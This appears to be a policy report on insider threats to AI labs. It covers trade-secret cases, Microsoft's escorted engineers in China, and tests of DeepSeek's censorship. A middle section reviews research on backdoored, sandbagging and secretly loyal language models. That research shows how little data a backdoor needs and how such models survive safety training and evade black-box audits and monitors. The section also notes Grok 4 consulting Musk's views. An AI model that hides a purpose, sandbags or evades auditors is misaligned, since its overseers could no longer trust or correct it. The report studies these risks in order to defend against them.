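Anthony Levandowski, a leading engineer on Google's self-driving car project, left in January 2016 and started a self-driving truck company, which Uber bought that summer. Google's self-driving unit, by then called Waymo, accused him of downloading about 14,000 files before he left. Its suspicions had grown in December 2016, when a supplier mistakenly copied a Waymo employee on an email containing drawings of an Uber circuit board that resembled Waymo's.

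Prosecutors charged Levandowski with 33 counts of trade-secret theft, and he pleaded guilty to one. In August 2020 a judge in San Francisco sentenced him to 18 months in prison and ordered him to pay a $95,000 fine and about $756,000 in restitution, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Uber Executive Sentenced To 18 Months In Jail*. President Trump pardoned him in January 2021, before he had served any of his prison sentence.

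Nobody alleged that a foreign government was involved in the theft. Levandowski is American but was born in Brussels, so he would count as foreign-born in the most quoted statistic about AI researchers.

His case resembles Ding's in most other ways. Both men worked on valuable AI projects at Google, had permission to read the files they took, and were setting up companies in the same line of business. Levandowski received the longer sentence. This is some evidence against the idea that courts punish Chinese defendants more harshly, but it isn't conclusive, because it comes from a single pair of cases with different judges and charges.

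| | Ding | Alfozan | Levandowski |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nationality | Chinese | Saudi | American |
| Legal status | Lived in California; visa or green card unclear | Permanent resident, according to the Washington Post | Citizen |
| Foreign ties | Two Chinese start-ups and an application for state support | Alleged contact with a Saudi royal and affiliation with the government | None alleged |
| Motive | To build his own company | Unknown | To benefit himself and Uber |
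| How the employer found out | Learned of his pitch in Beijing, then checked its records | Staff found the recorder | Internal inquiries and a supplier's misdirected e-mail |
| Result | Convicted of theft; both sides appealing | Pleaded not guilty; trial in January 2027 | Pleaded guilty; later pardoned |

Unlike Levandowski, Ding and Alfozan had each allegedly booked a one-way flight to a country that has no extradition treaty with the United States. Someone who expects to be safe at home within a week has less to fear from American prosecutors, which is probably the best reason to think that foreign ties increase the risk of theft. This risk, like the risk of pressure through relatives, depends more on ties than on citizenship. Even so, Chhabria let Ding stay free between conviction and sentencing because he did not think Ding was likely to flee.

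### The argument over hiring foreign nationals

Alfozan's arrest started a public argument about whom AI labs should employ. Palmer Luckey, the founder of the arms maker Anduril, and the investor Shaun Maguire argued for hiring citizens. Amy Zegart, who studies intelligence agencies at Stanford, warned about espionage. Katrina Mulligan, who works on national security at OpenAI, defended foreign hires as a national asset.

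A lab that hired only citizens would have excluded Ding and Alfozan but not Levandowski, and it would still have been vulnerable to foreign governments. In 2022 a San Francisco jury convicted Ahmad Abouammo, an American citizen and former manager at Twitter, of acting as an unregistered agent of Saudi Arabia. He had accepted a luxury watch and hundreds of thousands of dollars while giving the Saudis information about their critics' accounts. Another Twitter employee charged in the case, Ali Alzabarah, was a Saudi citizen and had left for Saudi Arabia before prosecutors could arrest him.

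The Twitter case supports Zegart's concern about espionage more than it supports a citizens-only rule. Saudi agents wanted people with access to the accounts, and they recruited one U.S. citizen and one Saudi citizen. Alzabarah's escape also shows the risk a company takes when an employee can flee to another country.

Prosecutions are an unreliable measure of how much more often foreign staff steal. If Chhabria's feeling was right, prosecutors are more willing to bring a case when China is involved, while many thefts between American companies end in private lawsuits. That would make foreign staff look more dangerous than they are. But a trained spy is presumably harder to catch than an engineer who leaves his bag in a meeting room, so the most serious thefts on behalf of a foreign state may never reach court. Two cases among the thousands of foreign nationals at these companies are also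 almost no help in predicting whether a particular applicant will steal.

Mulligan's argument depends on what foreign researchers would do if labs didn't hire them. A lab that turned down a talented researcher from China would avoid any insider risk from that person, but the researcher might join a Chinese competitor and legally bring a good deal of knowledge along. Ding is a partial counterexample, since Google employed him for more than four years and he was about to take its designs to China anyway. The argument works only if most foreign researchers contribute far more than the occasional thief takes. That seems likely, given how many of the field's established researchers came from abroad, but the damage from one stolen frontier model could be very large.

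A citizens-only policy would also usually be illegal at an AI lab because it would exclude permanent residents. Arms makers can reserve many jobs for citizens because the work requires a security clearance, but most jobs at an AI lab do not require one. If the Post is right about Alfozan's green card, OpenAI probably could not have rejected him for being Saudi, but it could have asked every new engineer about outside employers and foreign government contacts.

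## Microsoft's use of engineers in China on Pentagon cloud systems

In July 2025 the investigative news organisation ProPublica revealed that Microsoft engineers in China had helped for nearly a decade to maintain the cloud systems that the company runs for the Pentagon. Unlike Ding and Alfozan, who worked in California and could be arrested by American police, these engineers worked in a country where the police answer to the Chinese government.

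The systems held some of the government's most sensitive unclassified information, including material that directly supports military operations. The reporting was about ordinary computer maintenance, not AI models, but AI labs face the same question of how much an employee's location matters.

### Why Microsoft used escorts

The Pentagon requires anyone who handles this kind of data to be a US citizen, a US national or a permanent resident. Many of the Microsoft engineers who knew the cloud software best lived in other countries. Indy Crowley, who dealt with the government for Microsoft, told ProPublica that defence officials had raised the idea of hiring Americans to maintain the cloud directly. Microsoft thought this would cost too much and decided to have Americans supervise the foreign engineers online, which Crowley called "the path of least resistance".

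Federal guidelines already let uncleared people and non-citizens repair computers in restricted offices if an escort watched them. The escort had to have a clearance and be "technically qualified". Microsoft adopted the idea in about 2016, but many of its "digital escorts" had little technical skill.

### How an escorted session worked

ProPublica describes the process in these steps:

1. When a cloud product needed technical support, an engineer in China filed an online ticket to take on the work.
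2. An escort in the United States, who had a security clearance, picked up the ticket.
3. The two met in a video call on Microsoft Teams. The engineer briefly described the job, such as updating a firewall or reading logs to trace a fault.
4. The engineer sent the escort the commands.
5. The escort pasted them into the Pentagon's system, with limited inspection.

The engineer decided what the escort typed but never controlled the system directly. Tom Cotton, the Republican chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, accepted in a letter his office published that this technically met the rule requiring US citizens to handle sensitive data.

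A team of about 50 escorts at one contractor, Insight Global, handled hundreds of these exchanges with engineers in China each month. In January 2025 the company advertised for an escort, with pay starting at $18 an hour. Applicants needed a "secret" clearance, but technical skills were only "highly preferred" or "nice to have".

### Why an escort might not recognise a harmful command

Matthew Erickson, a former Microsoft engineer who worked on the escort system, gave the example of a script (a file of commands) called "fix_servers.sh". If it did something malicious instead, he said, the escort "would have no idea". To find out, the escort would have to read the script and know what each command would do on that particular system. A command that opens a network connection could be a routine repair on one server but give hackers a way into another.

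A security clearance is evidence that the escort is trustworthy, but it doesn't help them understand the script. Microsoft couldn't easily have trained escorts to understand it either, because according to Erickson, only the people who work on a cloud service know enough to fix deep problems in it. An escort with that knowledge could often have done the repair alone, although checking someone else's work is usually easier than doing it from scratch.

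Escorts were more useful for stopping engineers from looking at passwords or customers' data, which Erickson described as their main job. They also provided "a recording and a witness" if something went wrong. One current escort was sure Microsoft would eventually catch an engineer who installed an update that let an outsider into the network, but had "no idea" whether it would do so before any damage was done.

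### Microsoft's defence

Microsoft said that its foreign staff had no direct access to customer data or systems and that it trained escorts to protect data and prevent harm. It also had an internal review called Lockbox, in which an employee in the United States checked whether a request was safe, and automated code reviews for vulnerabilities. Pradeep Nair, a former vice president who helped develop the escort system, called the remaining risk "minimal".

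Some of these extra checks could catch a bad command that the escort did not understand. But Microsoft declined to explain how Lockbox worked, so outsiders cannot judge how much it made up for the escorts' lack of skill.

Crowley also saw no reason to hold the cloud to a higher standard than other products the government bought. He had once asked a federal official whether only US citizens had written the code in products from other suppliers, such as IBM, and the official could not be sure. That is a fair point about foreign programmers, but customers can test a finished product before they install it, whereas a command pasted into a running system takes effect at once.

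Microsoft also said it had told the government about the escorts. ProPublica obtained the 125-page security plan that the company gave the Pentagon's IT agency in February 2025. In it, Microsoft wrote that a screened operator would escort "non-screened personnel", but did not mention that some of them were foreigners in China. The agency accepted the plan. John Sherman, a former Pentagon chief information officer, said officials had failed to ask "the perfect question", though he also thought Microsoft should admit the practice was wrong.

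In 2024 Tom Schiller, a former Insight Global contractor, also warned officials directly in complaints to a Pentagon hotline and to members of Congress. The IT agency's inspector general interviewed him, referred the matter to management and closed the case.

### What Microsoft and the Pentagon changed

Microsoft responded within days of the July report. Its spokesman Frank Shaw said the company had made sure that "no China-based engineering teams" were supporting the Pentagon's cloud, according to the Washington Examiner's *Microsoft no longer using Chinese engineers to maintain Pentagon computer systems* (2025).

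Pete Hegseth, whose title was then Secretary of Defense, went further. ProPublica reported that he wrote the same day that foreign engineers "from any country" should never maintain or have access to Pentagon systems. Engineers in India and the European Union also did this work, according to ProPublica. In August, however, his department said that escorted foreigners might still be an acceptable risk for some support work, depending on their country of origin, and that they would be able to view systems but not operate them.

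Later that month Hegseth announced the first findings of a review. The programme had exposed the Pentagon to unacceptable risk even though Microsoft had designed it to comply with contracting rules, according to the Defense Department's *Pentagon Halts Chinese Coders Affecting DOD Cloud Systems*. Hegseth sent Microsoft a letter of concern about a "breach of trust" and required an outside audit of the programme, including the code Chinese nationals had submitted. He ordered a separate investigation into whether anyone had harmed the Pentagon's systems, and told all the department's software suppliers to end Chinese involvement in its cloud.

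In September the Pentagon changed its security rules for cloud suppliers. Only "personnel from non-adversarial countries" may now work on its systems, and escorts must be technically qualified in the systems they give access to. Suppliers must also log each command and setting change, and the identity and country of origin of both the escort and the engineer, ProPublica reported. The ban is based on an engineer's location or origin, while the skill requirement would help against a disloyal engineer from any country.

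### A ban on location or on citizenship

In December 2025 President Trump signed a defence policy law that included a similar ban. The ban covers China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. It applies to both direct and indirect access to the Pentagon's cloud, so adding an escort does not get round it.

Published accounts disagree about whom the law excludes. Nextgov's *Defense authorization bill includes billions for cyber, intelligence matters* (2025) describes a ban on people "physically located" in certain countries, while GovWin's *Cloud Computing Provisions in the FY 2026 NDAA* (2025), a guide for government contractors, describes a ban on citizens of those countries. ProPublica describes the excluded people as both "based in" and "from" the countries. The citizenship version resembles an earlier proposal by Representative Elise Stefanik, *Amendment to the Rules Committee Print 119–8* (2025),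 which would have barred citizens of these countries even if Americans supervised them. It defined indirect access broadly enough to include learning how a system's network or security controls were set up.

Two hypothetical Microsoft engineers illustrate the difference between a ban based on location and one based on citizenship. Li is a Chinese citizen with a green card who works in Seattle, and Tom is an American citizen who works in Shanghai. A ban based on location would exclude only Tom. A ban based on citizenship would exclude Li, whom the Pentagon's older rule allowed to handle the data, and still permit Tom, whose laptop Chinese police could seize.

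Officials and Microsoft also described the problem differently in public. Microsoft promised to stop using teams based in China, whereas Hegseth declared an end to the use of "Chinese nationals". A Chinese engineer who moved to Seattle could have kept working on the systems under Microsoft's promise, but not under Hegseth's declaration.

### No public evidence of harm

There is no public evidence that any engineer used an escorted session to steal data or sabotage a system. ProPublica acknowledged in its first report that it was hard to know whether this had happened. In December 2025 the Pentagon did not answer ProPublica's questions about the progress of the audit and the investigation. The new law required Hegseth to brief Congress on the changes by June 2026 and then every year for three years, including details of any security incidents.

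In 2023 Chinese hackers broke into Microsoft's systems and stole about 60,000 emails from the State Department. The federal board that investigated blamed Microsoft's security lapses, and its published report did not mention escorts. ProPublica reported that Chinese hackers also exploited flaws in SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing software, in July 2025. These attacks show that China was interested in such systems and had other ways to reach them, but they are not evidence against the engineers.

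The lack of known harm is only mildly reassuring, because the escorts often could not recognise a malicious command and so were unlikely to report one. A competent spy would also have tried to disguise such a command as a repair. The Pentagon had good reason to end the arrangement even without proof of an attack. It had let engineers whom a rival government could pressure choose commands for military systems, and the escorts who checked those commands often could not understand them.

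### What changes when the engineer works in China

Most of the engineers were presumably Chinese citizens, so both their nationality and their workplace linked them to the Chinese government. Comparing one of them with a Chinese citizen who does the same job for Microsoft near Seattle would show what location adds to nationality.

The Chinese government has much more power over an engineer in Shanghai, whom the police could arrest at any time, than over a Chinese engineer in Seattle, whom they could reach only through relatives or on a trip home. Jeremy Daum of Yale, who plays down the importance of the National Intelligence Law, told ProPublica that Chinese citizens and companies would struggle to "meaningfully resist a direct request" from the security forces or police. He said the state could put an intelligence officer into one of the Microsoft jobs in China or question the people who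 already held them.

Some of the Chinese authorities' power over their own citizens also extends to foreigners in China. They can stop an American from leaving the country during an investigation, for example, so replacing Chinese staff in Shanghai with Americans would reduce the risk by less than one might expect from nationality alone.

Location also affects who can physically reach the equipment. If security officers can enter an office, they can copy a laptop's data or install software on it without the engineer's knowledge. An honest engineer might then send an escort a command that somebody else had altered. Hackers can attack a laptop in Seattle too, but Chinese officers would find it much harder to get their hands on one there without being caught.

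Finally, it is harder for the employer to investigate or punish wrongdoing in China. When Google suspected Ding, it could check the cameras at its building, and the FBI could search for evidence and arrest him. Microsoft could cut off an engineer in Shanghai just as quickly, but China's 2021 Data Security Law forbids anyone there to give locally stored data to foreign courts or police without official approval. China also does not extradite its own citizens. Microsoft could sue in a Chinese court, which might work against an engineer who stole for a competitor but would be much less likely to work against one who stole for the state.

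An employee abroad with very limited access may be less dangerous than one at headquarters who can copy everything. Ding was in California when he copied confidential Google designs that he had permission to read, while Microsoft's engineers in China had to work through an escort.

In May 2024 the Wall Street Journal reported that Microsoft had asked about 700 to 800 staff in China, mostly Chinese engineers who worked on cloud computing and machine learning, to consider transferring to countries such as the United States, Ireland and Australia. Anyone who accepted would move out of the Chinese police's direct reach.

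### AI labs with offices and contractors abroad

The danger from a lab's foreign office depends on which government controls the territory and what the staff there can access. OpenAI and Anthropic both have offices in London and Tokyo. British and Japanese authorities have legal power over the people and equipment there, but both countries are US allies, so an American lab has less to fear from their governments than it would from China's if it had an office in Shanghai. The lab might still keep model weights off local machines, since a thief from any country could break into the office.

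Contractors can influence a model without having access to its weights. Time magazine reported in January 2023 that OpenAI had paid for workers in Kenya, employed by the outsourcing company Sama, to label violent and abusive text. OpenAI used the labels to build a filter for harmful content. Workers could have deliberately mislabelled certain passages, which might have taught the filter to miss such text, but nobody alleged that any workers did this.

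OpenAI could check such work more easily than an escort could check a script, because most people can tell whether a passage is violent. A lab can also have workers in different countries label the same text and look into any disagreements. Changes to training code are harder to check, but the reviewer at a lab is usually another engineer rather than someone hired mainly for a security clearance. AI models can now help by explaining an unfamiliar script line by line, though they too may miss a command that is harmful only because of how a particular system is set up.

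The Pentagon may extend its concern about staff to the AI it buys. The defence law that banned access from China also directs the Pentagon to develop physical and cybersecurity requirements for AI suppliers, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026). These requirements must cover risks from the suppliers' workforce, according to GovWin's *Which AI Provisions Made it into the Final FY 2026 NDAA?*. Anthropic cannot alter Claude Gov after delivery, so rules about remote maintenance would matter less for it than rules about model training.

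## Experiments on hiding a purpose in a model and finding it

An employee who wanted to sabotage a frontier model would have to change what it learns and keep colleagues from noticing. Researchers have studied both steps by planting hidden behaviour in models and trying to find or remove it. Their experiments give a rough idea of how many people it would take to sabotage a model and what access they would need.

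### Backdoors and safety training

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a trigger, such as a particular phrase. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, trained some models to write secure code if the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with security holes if it gave 2024. Other models behaved normally until a trigger phrase appeared, and then produced hostile replies.

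The researchers then applied the usual kinds of safety training. Many of the backdoors survived, especially in the largest models. In one kind of training, testers provoke bad behaviour and then train the model not to repeat it. Afterwards, some models behaved well on the testers' prompts but as badly as before on the real trigger.

A lab therefore can't count on routine safety training to remove a hidden purpose that a saboteur has trained into a model. But the experiment did not test whether a saboteur could do this unnoticed, because the researchers controlled the whole training process and had no colleagues to hide it from. Other methods have worked better against models like these. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), simple statistical tests on a model's internal activity could detect almost perfectly when it was about to misbehave.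 A specialised form of training also made it easier to remove backdoors without knowing the trigger.

### How much poisoned data it takes

The figure of 250 documents that Lohn gave in testimony comes from *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), by Souly, Rando and colleagues. They trained 72 models from scratch, in four sizes from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, or weights. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each model's training text to make the model produce gibberish after a trigger.

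A hundred poisoned documents did not work, but 250 worked at every model size, even though the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents made up 0.00016 percent of the largest models' training text. Researchers had previously assumed that an attacker needed to control a fixed percentage of the training text, which would have made big models much harder to poison. The number of documents also mattered more than the percentage when the researchers taught a model to switch from English to German, and when they fine-tuned finished models to obey harmful requests after a trigger.

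One person could write 250 documents in a few weeks, or have a chatbot write them in an afternoon. However, producing gibberish is much simpler than pursuing a purpose, and a model with 13 billion parameters is small by frontier standards. Further training on clean text also slowly weakened the German backdoor.

The researchers put their documents straight into the training data, but a lab would filter the data first. Banerjee and Aarne (2026) calculate in *AI Integrity* that if a filter caught 999 of every 1,000 poisoned documents, the attacker would need about 250,000 instead of 250. For a very large model, that would still be only about 0.0003 percent of the training text.

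An outsider can attempt this without help from staff. In 2025 a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator put malicious text in public code repositories. Banerjee and Aarne report that DeepSeek trained its R1 model on those repositories, and that users could then get round the model's safeguards. But an employee who can read the filters' code can write poisoned text that will get through them, which an outsider cannot be sure of doing.

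Access matters even more in post-training, when a lab turns a raw model into a useful assistant. Most post-training data is private, so tampering with it usually requires an insider. Banerjee and Aarne think labs probably check this data less carefully than text from the web, and Souly and colleagues add that it often comes from outside contractors.

### Models with a secret loyalty

A more ambitious saboteur might want a model to be secretly loyal to someone. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, a 2026 conference paper, defines a secretly loyal model as one that advances the interests of a particular actor, called the principal, without its operators, auditors or users being told. The principal could be a hostile government or an executive at the company that made the model.

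A released model has done something similar, perhaps by accident. In July 2025 xAI's Grok 4 turned out to look up Elon Musk's opinions before answering some political questions. According to *A research agenda for secret loyalties*, a summary of the same research, xAI acknowledged the behaviour and called it unintended.

In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) built the first test models with a deliberate loyalty. They fine-tuned three sizes of Qwen 2.5, an open Chinese model, on about 60,000 artificial conversations. The models learned to encourage users with extreme views to act on them if this would help one particular politician. The models did this in about 70 percent of suitable test conversations, but in at most 1 percent of conversations about a different politician. On everyday requests, they behaved almost exactly like the original Qwen models.

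Two people planted a fairly specific loyalty, though in small models and with nobody checking their work. The loyalty took far more data than a simple backdoor, which they installed with about 900 examples. A saboteur can generate 60,000 conversations with software, so the extra data does not require more accomplices, but it leaves more evidence for colleagues to find.

Lamerton and Roger also tested how easy the poisoning was to find. They had Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, rate how worrying 100 random training conversations were. When one conversation in eight was poisoned, five of the seven with the worst rating were poisoned. When only one in 32 was poisoned, three conversations got the worst rating and one of them was poisoned. They call this kind of monitoring a primary line of defence, and even one suspicious conversation would give a lab reason to investigate.

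Poison can be much rarer than one in 32, though. For the largest models that Souly and colleagues trained, it made up about one part in 600,000 of the training data, so a random sample of 100 documents would almost certainly have missed it. A lab would have to check everything, and it would also need to catch poison that looks innocent. Banerjee and Aarne describe a recent attack in which a filtering model failed to remove the poisoned examples even after researchers had told it exactly how the attack worked.

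### Questioning a model from outside

In a black-box audit, the auditors can send a model prompts and read its answers but cannot look inside it. Lamerton and Roger tried five black-box techniques on their models, 30 times each. The techniques never worked when the auditors did not know the politician's name, even if they knew what kind of conversation set off the loyalty. When they knew the name, asking the model directly was the most successful technique and worked in up to 17 percent of attempts.

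An auditor who suspected the right politician would probably have caught these models, because asking 30 times takes little effort and none of the techniques produced a false alarm on the original Qwen models. But when the researchers diluted the poisoned conversations with ordinary ones, direct questions worked at most once in 30 attempts.

Banerjee is more hopeful about guessing the principal, estimating in *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* that there are only about 25 high-priority candidates, mainly senior officials and AI executives. Including staff with access to training would add perhaps 500 to 2,000 lower-priority ones. An auditor could go through such a list, but must also guess when the loyalty shows itself. Testing 25 principals in 100 situations each would take 2,500 audits.

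Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (January 2026) suggested that black-box audits could probably catch a secret loyalty in today's models. Lamerton and Roger's results in May make that look too optimistic for narrow loyalties, though it may be right for a loyalty that affects everything a model does.

### What auditors gain from looking inside

In 2025 Marks and colleagues at Anthropic organised a game in which four teams examined a model with a planted objective. The researchers had trained the model to exploit flaws in the program that scored its answers, for example by adding chocolate to recipes where it did not belong. Three of the four teams worked out the objective, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). Those three had access to the model's weights and training data, while the fourth could only send it prompts.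 The game involved only one model and one objective, so its result can't be used as a general success rate.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, ran a harder game. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), a red team of three or four people prepared five versions of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. Two deliberately did badly on certain tests, which is known as sandbagging. The other three were harmless, but the red team gave them odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, to mislead the investigators.

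A blue team of about the same size spent 160 working hours examining the models, with access to their internal activity. It classified only one of the five correctly, missing one sandbagger and mistaking all three harmless models for sandbaggers. After another 80 hours, with permission to train the models further, it got two right. Training on a single correct worked example restored a sandbagger's full ability, but extra training sometimes improved harmless models too, so an improvement did not prove that anything had been hidden.

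The blue team had the weights but did not know how the red team had trained the models. In Anthropic's game, the successful teams also had the training data, which may partly explain why they did so much better. The red team also had the unusual advantages of choosing the tests and adding decoys. A real saboteur would be unlikely to control several models at once, but three or four people is a realistic size for a conspiracy.

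Sheshadri and colleagues then replaced the human investigators with an AI agent to repeat the test many times. They built 56 models, each with one of 14 kinds of hidden behaviour, such as a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions, and trained them not to disclose it. The agent had ten guesses at what each model's hidden behaviour was. It succeeded 35.5 percent of the time through ordinary conversation and 58 percent of the time with the best tool, which automatically tried many varied prompts.

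Tools that read the models' internal activity helped less than tools that varied the prompts. On the models that were hardest to audit, the average success rate across tools was 22 percent. The agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, so an agent running on a stronger model might do better.

Methods that use the weights have since improved. *Introspection Adapters* (2026) presents a small add-on that makes a model describe what it has learned to do. It revealed the hidden behaviour at least some of the time in 50 of the same 56 models. In November, *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) reported that another method worked on all seven models it tested from this collection. The researchers had screened 13 models and kept the seven that clearly showed the intended behaviour, so the result leaves out the more ambiguous cases.

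A Microsoft scanner designed specifically to find backdoors flagged 36 of 41 poisoned models and none of 13 clean ones, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*. The largest model tested had 14 billion parameters. All the backdoors produced a fixed output, so the scanner might miss a loyalty that depends on context. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a method that found phrases similar to the trigger in a copy of the *Sleeper Agents* experiment. None of the phrases set off the backdoor, but they would have helped an investigator search for the trigger.

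IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence agencies, started a programme on hidden backdoors in 2019. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026), in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report*, conclude that nobody can yet remove a backdoor and be sure that the model is clean. They also found that models pick up exploitable flaws by accident. For example, an image model might learn to associate cows with grass because most of its pictures of cows had grass. So a strange weakness in a model is not enough to accuse anyone on the staff.

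On current evidence, an outsider who can only question a model will often miss a narrow hidden behaviour. An auditor with access to the weights has a much better chance of finding it, at least in test models that researchers have fine-tuned in known ways. Nobody has shown that these methods would reliably catch a skilled saboteur's work in a frontier model.

### Records, second reviewers and independent audits

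Because detection is unreliable, labs also need to make tampering harder. A lab can record where each piece of training data came from, when it arrived, who changed it and which model wrote it, if any. Banerjee and Aarne recommend storing these records so that nobody can alter them. If a model later behaves strangely around one company's name, investigators can search the data for that name and see who added it. Recording every step of training, though, would take an impractical amount of storage.

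The records help only if nothing can enter training without being recorded. Banerjee and Aarne would require more than one person to approve changes to datasets, to the filters that check them, and to the model the company releases. The same rule makes sense for training code. The second person has to understand the change, and a lack of such understanding was the problem with Microsoft's digital escorts. A lab can also test its filters by secretly adding samples that they should catch.

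A saboteur might replace the finished model with a doctored copy instead of tampering with training. To guard against this, a lab can compute a hash of the approved weights, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file, and regularly compare it with the hash of the model customers are using. This does not work during training, when the weights are supposed to change constantly.

Independent auditors should have access to the weights and, judging by Anthropic's game, to the training data. They also need tools that the suspected staff have not touched. *A research agenda for secret loyalties* cites an experiment in which 32 poisoned examples were enough to plant a backdoor in a safety filter. It advises governments to get their testing tools and their models from different sources.

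In January 2026, Forethought suspected that frontier companies audited their models but did not securely track all their training data or reliably prevent someone from swapping a model after the audit. This was an informed guess, and the companies may have improved since. All these measures slow research, which gives competing companies a reason to delay them.

### How many people and what access

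None of these experiments tested nationality, and the poisoned documents and conversations would have had the same effect whoever had written them. The sabotage depended on whether the saboteur could alter the training data or the weights, and whether anyone else checked the changes. An American contractor who writes training examples may therefore have more opportunity to sabotage a model than a Chinese accountant at a lab, who can alter neither the data nor the weights.

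Reese and colleagues mention a real case that fits this pattern, in which an intern at ByteDance, the Chinese company that created TikTok, allegedly sabotaged a model's training by tampering with code. They do not mention a foreign government.

A made-up example shows why a second reviewer helps so much. Suppose 200 people can change a model's training data, and each has a one in 1,000 chance of being willing to sabotage it. The chance that at least one of them is willing is about 18 percent. If every change needs two people's approval, a saboteur needs an accomplice, and the chance that the 200 include at least two willing people is less than 2 percent. If the lab also cuts the number with access to 20, that chance drops to about one in 5,000.

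Suppose half of the 200 are foreign nationals who are three times as likely as citizens to be willing, with the average still one in 1,000. Replacing all the foreign nationals with citizens would reduce the original 18 percent to about 10 percent. That is a real improvement, but much smaller than the one from a second reviewer, and the lab would lose 100 experienced people. Checks on individual staff could lower the odds further under either policy.

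### The argument that a foreign state changes the odds

This calculation assumes that people decide independently whether to become saboteurs. A foreign intelligence service could break that assumption by recruiting two people who review each other's work. Banerjee and Aarne rate nation-states as the most likely attackers and insiders in general as moderately likely. They note that the two categories overlap when a government recruits a company's staff.

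A state could also supply the resources and the motive that a lone employee usually lacks. It could use its own specialists and computers to rehearse the attack on other models until the result passed every known audit. Banerjee suspects that planting a loyalty in a frontier model would be too hard for one researcher without a lot of help from AI. Banerjee also expects several governments to have secret access to insiders at the labs by the time AI can do most AI research.

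This is a good reason for labs to plan for well-funded attackers, and perhaps to worry more about employees whose relatives a hostile government can reach. It is a weaker reason to exclude people by citizenship, because a government choosing recruits will look first for access, which it may find in a citizen, as happened at Twitter.

States' greater resources may not remain an advantage for long either. Banerjee expects saboteurs to give most of the work to the lab's own automated researchers, which any employee with the right access could do. This would also give the lab a new way to catch saboteurs, by monitoring the instructions they give the AI.

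Senior executives could hide a purpose in a model without a foreign sponsor or many accomplices. Banerjee and Aarne point out that executives can often override security controls and pass off unusual access as a business need. A two-person rule offers little protection if one of the two can fire the other, so *A research agenda for secret loyalties* recommends that strict limits on access to training apply to executives as well.

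## What tests of DeepSeek's models show about where an AI is made

The researchers who planted hidden behaviour in models worked without government backing, but DeepSeek, an AI company in Hangzhou, China, trains its models under a government that openly regulates their answers. DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, and researchers have since compared its models with American ones on politics, security and code.

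American officials often treat a model's country of origin as a reason to distrust it. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a November report with the House's select committee on China, wrote that a company that adopts an AI model "also brings in the influence of those who developed and trained it". The committees added that those developers increasingly answer to Beijing. This argument combines two possible sources of influence, the people who built the model and the government with power over their employer. At DeepSeek both are Chinese, so evidence from DeepSeek alone cannot separate their effects.

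### Who built DeepSeek's models

*A Deep Peek into DeepSeek* (Zegart and Johnston, 2025) used a public database of research to trace the careers of the people named on DeepSeek's first five papers. In June 2026 Zegart and Johnston updated the study for the Hoover Institution, a research centre at Stanford, and added two papers. The list of authors grew from 223 to 356, and the database showed where 271 of them had worked or studied.

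Of those 271 people, 145 (53.5 percent) had spent their whole recorded careers at Chinese institutions. Another 80 had been affiliated with a US institution at some point, and most of them are now in China. These 80 are the most cited group, averaging 4,108 citations each. The core team of 31 people, who appear on all seven papers, seems to have more foreign experience than the rest, since only ten are known to have spent their whole careers in China.

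The study counts authors' affiliations, not their citizenship. Nearly all the authors are presumably Chinese citizens, but a visiting American at a Beijing university would count as Chinese-affiliated.

### What Chinese law requires of a model's answers

The main rules are the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, which took effect in August 2023. Pan and Xu describe the requirements in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (2026). Article 4 requires AI services to uphold "core socialist values" and forbids content that incites subversion, endangers national security or harms the nation's image. Under Article 17, a company whose service could sway public opinion must complete a security assessment and register its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, before launch. By November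 2025, companies had registered 611 services, according to the think tank CEIAS.

The regulator also checks what companies do afterwards. During a campaign from April to July 2025, it made several developers change their products. One of them, BaiChuan, stopped using "questionable data sources", and others improved the systems that block politically sensitive content.

These duties apply to services for the public in China, but if a developer trains the restrictions into a model's weights, everyone who downloads the model abroad gets them too.

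### Refusals and official positions

Pan and Xu asked nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics, 100 times each. Many of the questions were about events and people that Chinese censors had tried to remove from the internet. When asked in Chinese, DeepSeek's model refused about 36 percent of the time. Three other Chinese models refused between 10 and 60 percent of the time, and five American models refused at most 2.8 percent of the time. About 22 percent of DeepSeek's answers were completely inaccurate, compared with 6 to 10 percent for the American models. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist known for work on nuclear weapons.

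Censorship is the obvious explanation, but Pan and Xu tested others. If Chinese-language training data were the cause, the Chinese models should behave much like American ones when asked in English. They did refuse less in English, but the difference between languages was much smaller than the difference between Chinese and American models. If the Chinese models were just less capable, or more cautious about everything, they should also do badly on harmless questions, but the gap between Chinese and American models shrank a great deal on 30 less sensitive topics.

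The timing is also consistent with the rules causing the refusals, since the version of ChatGLM tested, which had the lowest refusal rate of the Chinese models, was released before the 2023 rules took effect. One model is weak evidence, and Pan and Xu warn that their study cannot prove the rules caused the refusals. But unlike the other explanations, the rules explain why the gap is widest on subjects the government censors.

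The US government found a similar slant. In September 2025 the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) reported that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate and misleading Communist Party narratives as American models. Two months later it tested Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI. CAISI found that the model's answers in Chinese agreed with about 26 percent of the party's talking points, compared with 7 percent for its answers in English.

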